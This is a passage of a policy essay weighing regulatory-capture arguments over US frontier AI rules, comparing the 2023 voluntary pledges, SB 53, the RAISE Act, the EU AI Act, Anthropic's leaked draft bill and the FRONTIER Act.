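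Adam Thierer of R Street makes a related argument about the number of rules. In *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"* (2025), he told Congress that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in less than five months. Like Representative Obernolte, he worried about entrepreneurs in garages, who would face hundreds of different definitions and compliance requirements. He supported the proposed moratorium, citing a 1998 law on internet taxes and a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight as precedents. He noted that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had signed a major AI law and then asked Congress to override it. Conflicting state laws would burden a small firm more than a large one. But a single strict federal law would also remove the conflict, so this argument supports uniform rules more clearly than it supports weak ones.

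David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that the plan would impose fixed costs "that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models, and that it could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The strength of this objection depends largely on which models such a law would cover. Amodei's June proposal applied only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which would exempt most small developers. But the exemption could also cover small models that anyone can download and modify, which worry safety advocates.

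Kak has answered the claim that regulation entrenches large firms by saying that small AI companies depend on those firms with or without the rules. Her support for antitrust enforcement and limits on data collection suggests another reply, that some strict rules fall mainly on dominant companies because they hold the most data and own the platforms. The fixed-cost argument is weak against such rules but much stronger against the audits and assessments that Kak also wants.

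Small companies also have an interest in how AI is regulated. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes San Francisco founders and venture capitalists as delighted with the administration's hands-off approach. If benefiting from a policy were proof of regulatory capture, their benefit from weak rules would be proof of it too.

### The same accusation for opposite faults

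Kak and Sacks both think that powerful companies are shaping AI policy to serve their own interests. Kak expects the resulting rules to be too weak compared with the law that a public process might have produced, while Sacks expects them to be too strong compared with a market in which startups face few legal costs. Sacks's view is closer to Stigler's account, in which firms want the state to keep competitors out. Kak's argument is about companies controlling the policy agenda, which benefits them if the state never restricts their most profitable practices.

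The paper by Anderljung and colleagues could serve as evidence for either Kak or Sacks. It credits three people with significant writing and research, two of whom worked at OpenAI. Kak could object that company staff helped define the problem as one of severe risks from future models, and Sacks that they suggested licences, which would keep newcomers out. Company involvement alone doesn't show which of them is right.

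A single law could also have both faults. If compulsory audits became the box-ticking Kak has warned about but stayed expensive, small firms would struggle to pay for them and the public would be no safer.

### A compulsory test before release

A rule that the Trump administration considered in 2026 shows where these views differ. As The Next Web reported, an early draft of an executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing for frontier models. The White House scrapped that version in May, and in June Trump signed an order that instead asked companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days before release.

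Suppose Congress required the 90-day test and each test cost the developer $2 million. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.02 per cent of it on one test, while a startup with revenue of $10 million would spend 20 per cent. The large company could also keep selling its older models during the test, but a startup with a single product might have nothing to sell.

| View | Who gains | Who loses |
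|---|---|---|
| Soft law is better | Hardly anyone, if the test soon goes out of date | Users who wait longer for useful models, and developers who must run an obsolete test |
| Frameworks lead to law | The public, and careful companies whose rivals must now bear the same costs | Companies that had been skipping tests or ignoring the results |
| Strict rules favour large firms | Large developers | Startups, and customers who face higher prices and less choice |
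| Kak (partly inferred) | The public, if independent evaluators can stop a release; the developers, if they set the pass mark | Developers of harmful products in the first case, the public in the second |

With a computing threshold, the startup would pay nothing while it stayed below the limit, and the fixed-cost objection would be much weaker. The startup would have to pay once it trained a model large enough to challenge the leaders, which is when Sacks's concern about competition is most serious.

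Kak would care as much about which risks the test covers as about the standard for passing it. A chatbot like the Character.AI one in her 2025 testimony could pass tests for all four risks on Amodei's June list, because none of them concerns harm to the user.

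## What the record shows on the disputed points

### Whether companies kept the 2023 pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest check on the White House promises. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text. They applied these to 16 companies, the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

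The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, Anthropic second with 80, and Apple last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. The Forum's members also build many of the leading models, so they have more to publish about them, and the study did not measure what any company did before it signed. Both points weaken the case supporters of self-regulation could make that the gap shows the Forum works.

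Companies did best where disclosure was good for business. All 16 described what their models could do, which is also how they sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented testing for every risk that the pledge named, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. The commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws averaged 34 per cent. The weakest result was on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and eleven companies on zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

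A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which is different from finding that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish proof, and publishing details of their security might help thieves. Some scores were also generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study therefore supports Kak's complaint that outsiders can't hold companies to these promises, but it is much weaker evidence that the companies broke them.

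Companies can also loosen their frontier safety policies after publishing them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise overall risk whatever OpenAI did, which would limit what its own safeguards could achieve. It promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's. This reasoning is sensible for a single company, but it means that the least careful developer can weaken everyone else's promises. That is close to what Kak feared at Bletchley when she called the consensus on testing fragile.

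### Which practices became law

Several of the practices that companies had promised voluntarily are now legal duties.

| Law | Main duties on the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Publish and follow a frontier safety policy, publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
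| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish and follow a frontier safety policy, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| The EU's AI Act, with a code of practice published in July 2025 | Test the most capable general-purpose models, reduce their severe risks, secure them, and report serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

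Signing the EU code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The duties in the AI Act apply to every company that offers such a model in the EU, and the code is one way to show compliance. The European Commission gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026. For a developer with turnover of $10 billion, the European maximum would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

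These laws are good evidence for the view that company frameworks can lead to legislation. Twenty-six months after the White House event, SB 53 required large developers to publish a document that several companies already published. But a company in California still sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The state can punish it for ignoring its policy, but not for writing a lax one. If OpenAI made its April 2025 revision today, SB 53 would require it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but would not stop the change. Kak's objection to companies setting their own metrics therefore applies almost as well to the statute as to the voluntary frameworks.

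Stronger bills had also passed both state legislatures. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. SB 53 requires neither. New York's legislature had approved penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the governor negotiated these down to a tenth of those amounts. Technology companies had lobbied against both bills. Kak's own argument mostly lacks this sort of before-and-after comparison, which counts in her favour but doesn't establish why the governors acted. California's governor said that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost while ignoring whether anyone used them in risky settings, and New York's governor wanted a law close to California's.

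The claim that the pledges delayed legislation has less support. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models in the more than three years since the pledges, but partisan disagreement and the fight over preemption are at least as plausible causes as the pledges. The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, went to two House committees the day it was introduced in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action.

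### Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

Amodei has given an unusually direct account of a company's part in writing legislation. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reports a post from early December in which Amodei said he had believed SB 1047 was almost certain to fail unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. He said he therefore drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. After SB 53 passed, he wrote, Anthropic promoted stronger bills in five other states and played a key role in an Illinois law that he considers the strongest in the country. If he is right, a company helped strengthen the law in Illinois, which a simple version of the capture argument would not predict. His account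 also suggests how much a state legislature may need a large company's consent, although Anthropic's consent did not prevent the governor from vetoing SB 1047.

At the federal level, Anthropic drafted an entire bill. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, while the company was circulating it in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal court. Independent evaluators would register with the department and check the companies'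 models, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, but it would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced three months earlier. The two texts are more alike than the argument over them suggests. Both use California law's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Both let developers pay the auditors who check whether they follow their own policies, on the same condition about results, and both override state law on the same three subjects. The FRONTIER Act also makes the Commerce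 Department's emergency power the only way for the federal government to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft similarly bars other agencies from suspending a model.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill differ most on who may evaluate a model and how quickly the government can stop it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluators that judge the largest developers' safety measures need a federal licence. They must show that they are independent of the AI industry and get approval for their methods, and the department can revoke the licence. The requirement covers only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a startup would not have to pay for it. Anthropic's draft requires no licence and would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted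 that evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

In an emergency, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, without advance notice if there was no time to give it. The developer could ask for a hearing afterwards. Breaking the order could cost $10 million per violation for each day it continued, and anyone who broke it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Under Anthropic's draft, a court would hear the arguments before a model could be blocked. Hashim notes that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin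 of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought it might make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in a few places. Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security and with ways to handle failed containment and automated AI research. He also says Anthropic wrote it after already being the target of "a capricious executive branch". That gives the company an understandable reason to want a judge involved before the government can halt a product, but it doesn't explain why the draft lacks standards for evaluators.

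The FRONTIER Act has its own weaknesses. Commerce could raise the levels of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law, but could not lower them. If dangerous models became cheaper to build, only Congress could extend the law to their developers. The Act also protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

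### Anthropic's response

Anthropic at first defended the draft. A spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, promised changes. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI policy, quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that any preemption should be narrow and that new wording would make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators. He accepted that it was probably time to revisit the harm thresholds. He defended the role of the courts in decisions to block a model, but said that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz was not satisfied. He argued that some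 mistakes with frontier AI could be permanent, so the government must be able to stop a model first and argue about it later.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said in his December post that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's policy framework in legislative language, that his team had gone further than it was supposed to, and that he had not read the text. He took responsibility for the mistakes, including preemption language that was too broad. He described the draft as less than a real bill, which fits poorly with the spokesperson's call for Congress to act on it. According to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), he also promised that Anthropic would support the measures in his November plan and would want federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. A revised text would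 be a better guide to the company's position than either statement.

Anthropic's draft fits much of the June 2025 warning by Kak, West and Brennan about an "industry-scripted federal standard". A company wrote it, it would have overridden state laws on frontier safety, and it gave Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. But it went beyond the basic disclosure they expected, and it left in place the child-safety and civil-rights laws that are closer to the ones Kak defended before Congress. Amodei's promise of a federal minimum, if Anthropic keeps it, would also answer the strongest part of their objection.

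The FRONTIER Act also counts against the warning, because elected legislators sponsored a bill with a very similar override. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the aim as preventing "a patchwork of state regulations", an argument that large companies also make. We can't tell from their agreement who persuaded whom. Under the test that Carpenter and Moss propose, the draft is good evidence of what one company wanted when a stronger public text was already available, but not that the company changed the law, since Congress has adopted neither text.

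### Research on industry influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society in January and February 2024 to find out how industry influences policy. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of the information that reaches policymakers in 9.

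Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, which is closer to Kak's worry than to Sacks's. But most also thought that US policy on general-purpose AI had not yet been captured. The experts named 14 goals for regulation, which makes it harder to say when a policy has moved away from the public interest. The sample was small, the researchers found some of the experts through personal referrals, and the list may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The interviews support Kak's description of how influence works, but they are evidence against any claim that capture was already complete in early 2024.

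Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in 100 news articles about the EU's negotiations over its AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Using a list of 27 patterns of corporate influence drawn from earlier research and media reports, they found 249 cases. The most common were narratives that regulation burdens innovation and the avoidance of existing law, including through disputed interpretations of privacy, copyright and antitrust rules.

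The study is a useful catalogue of methods, but it is better evidence that companies try to shape the debate than that they succeed. A company that argues against a rule may fail, and one that breaks a privacy law has not necessarily influenced how the law was written. The 249 cases come from selected articles, and journalists write more about conflict than about routine cooperation. The four events also fell outside US lawmaking.

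### Competition, discrimination and privacy

Kak's complaint about missing subjects is easier to check, because it depends on what the texts contain.

| Subject | 2023 pledges | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Nothing | No limits on market power, but plans for a public computing cluster | Nothing | Not among its listed risks |
| Discrimination | Testing and research, with no required remedy | Nothing | No duty, but state civil-rights laws on the use of AI survive | No duty reported, but state civil-rights laws survive |
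| Privacy | Research and a general promise to advance privacy | Nothing | No duty, but state privacy laws on the use of AI survive | No duty reported, and outside the subjects on which it overrides state law |

The binding texts, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, are narrower than the voluntary one because they do not require the promised testing for discrimination. This supports Kak's view that an early list of risks can shape later laws, although legislators had another reason to limit these bills to catastrophic harm, since narrow bills are easier to pass.

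Other laws already cover much of what is missing. Federal civil-rights law forbids discrimination in employment and lending whether or not an employer or bank uses AI, and Illinois has amended its human rights law to cover AI in hiring specifically. California's general privacy law limits the collection and use of personal data to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate, which is close to the national data minimization rule Kak wants. The EU has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses, so one of the bright-line rules she proposes exists there in part.

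The FRONTIER Act could complicate state privacy law in marginal cases. It protects state laws on the use of AI, but that protection does not cover duties on developers over how they train a model. A state limit on training data should survive, because the Act overrides only state rules about catastrophic risk, but a developer would have an argument against it in court. US antitrust law applies to AI companies as it does to any others, and the EU's Digital Markets Act stops the largest platforms from favouring some of their own services. Neither gives smaller developers a general right to the computing resources that Kak says a few companies control.
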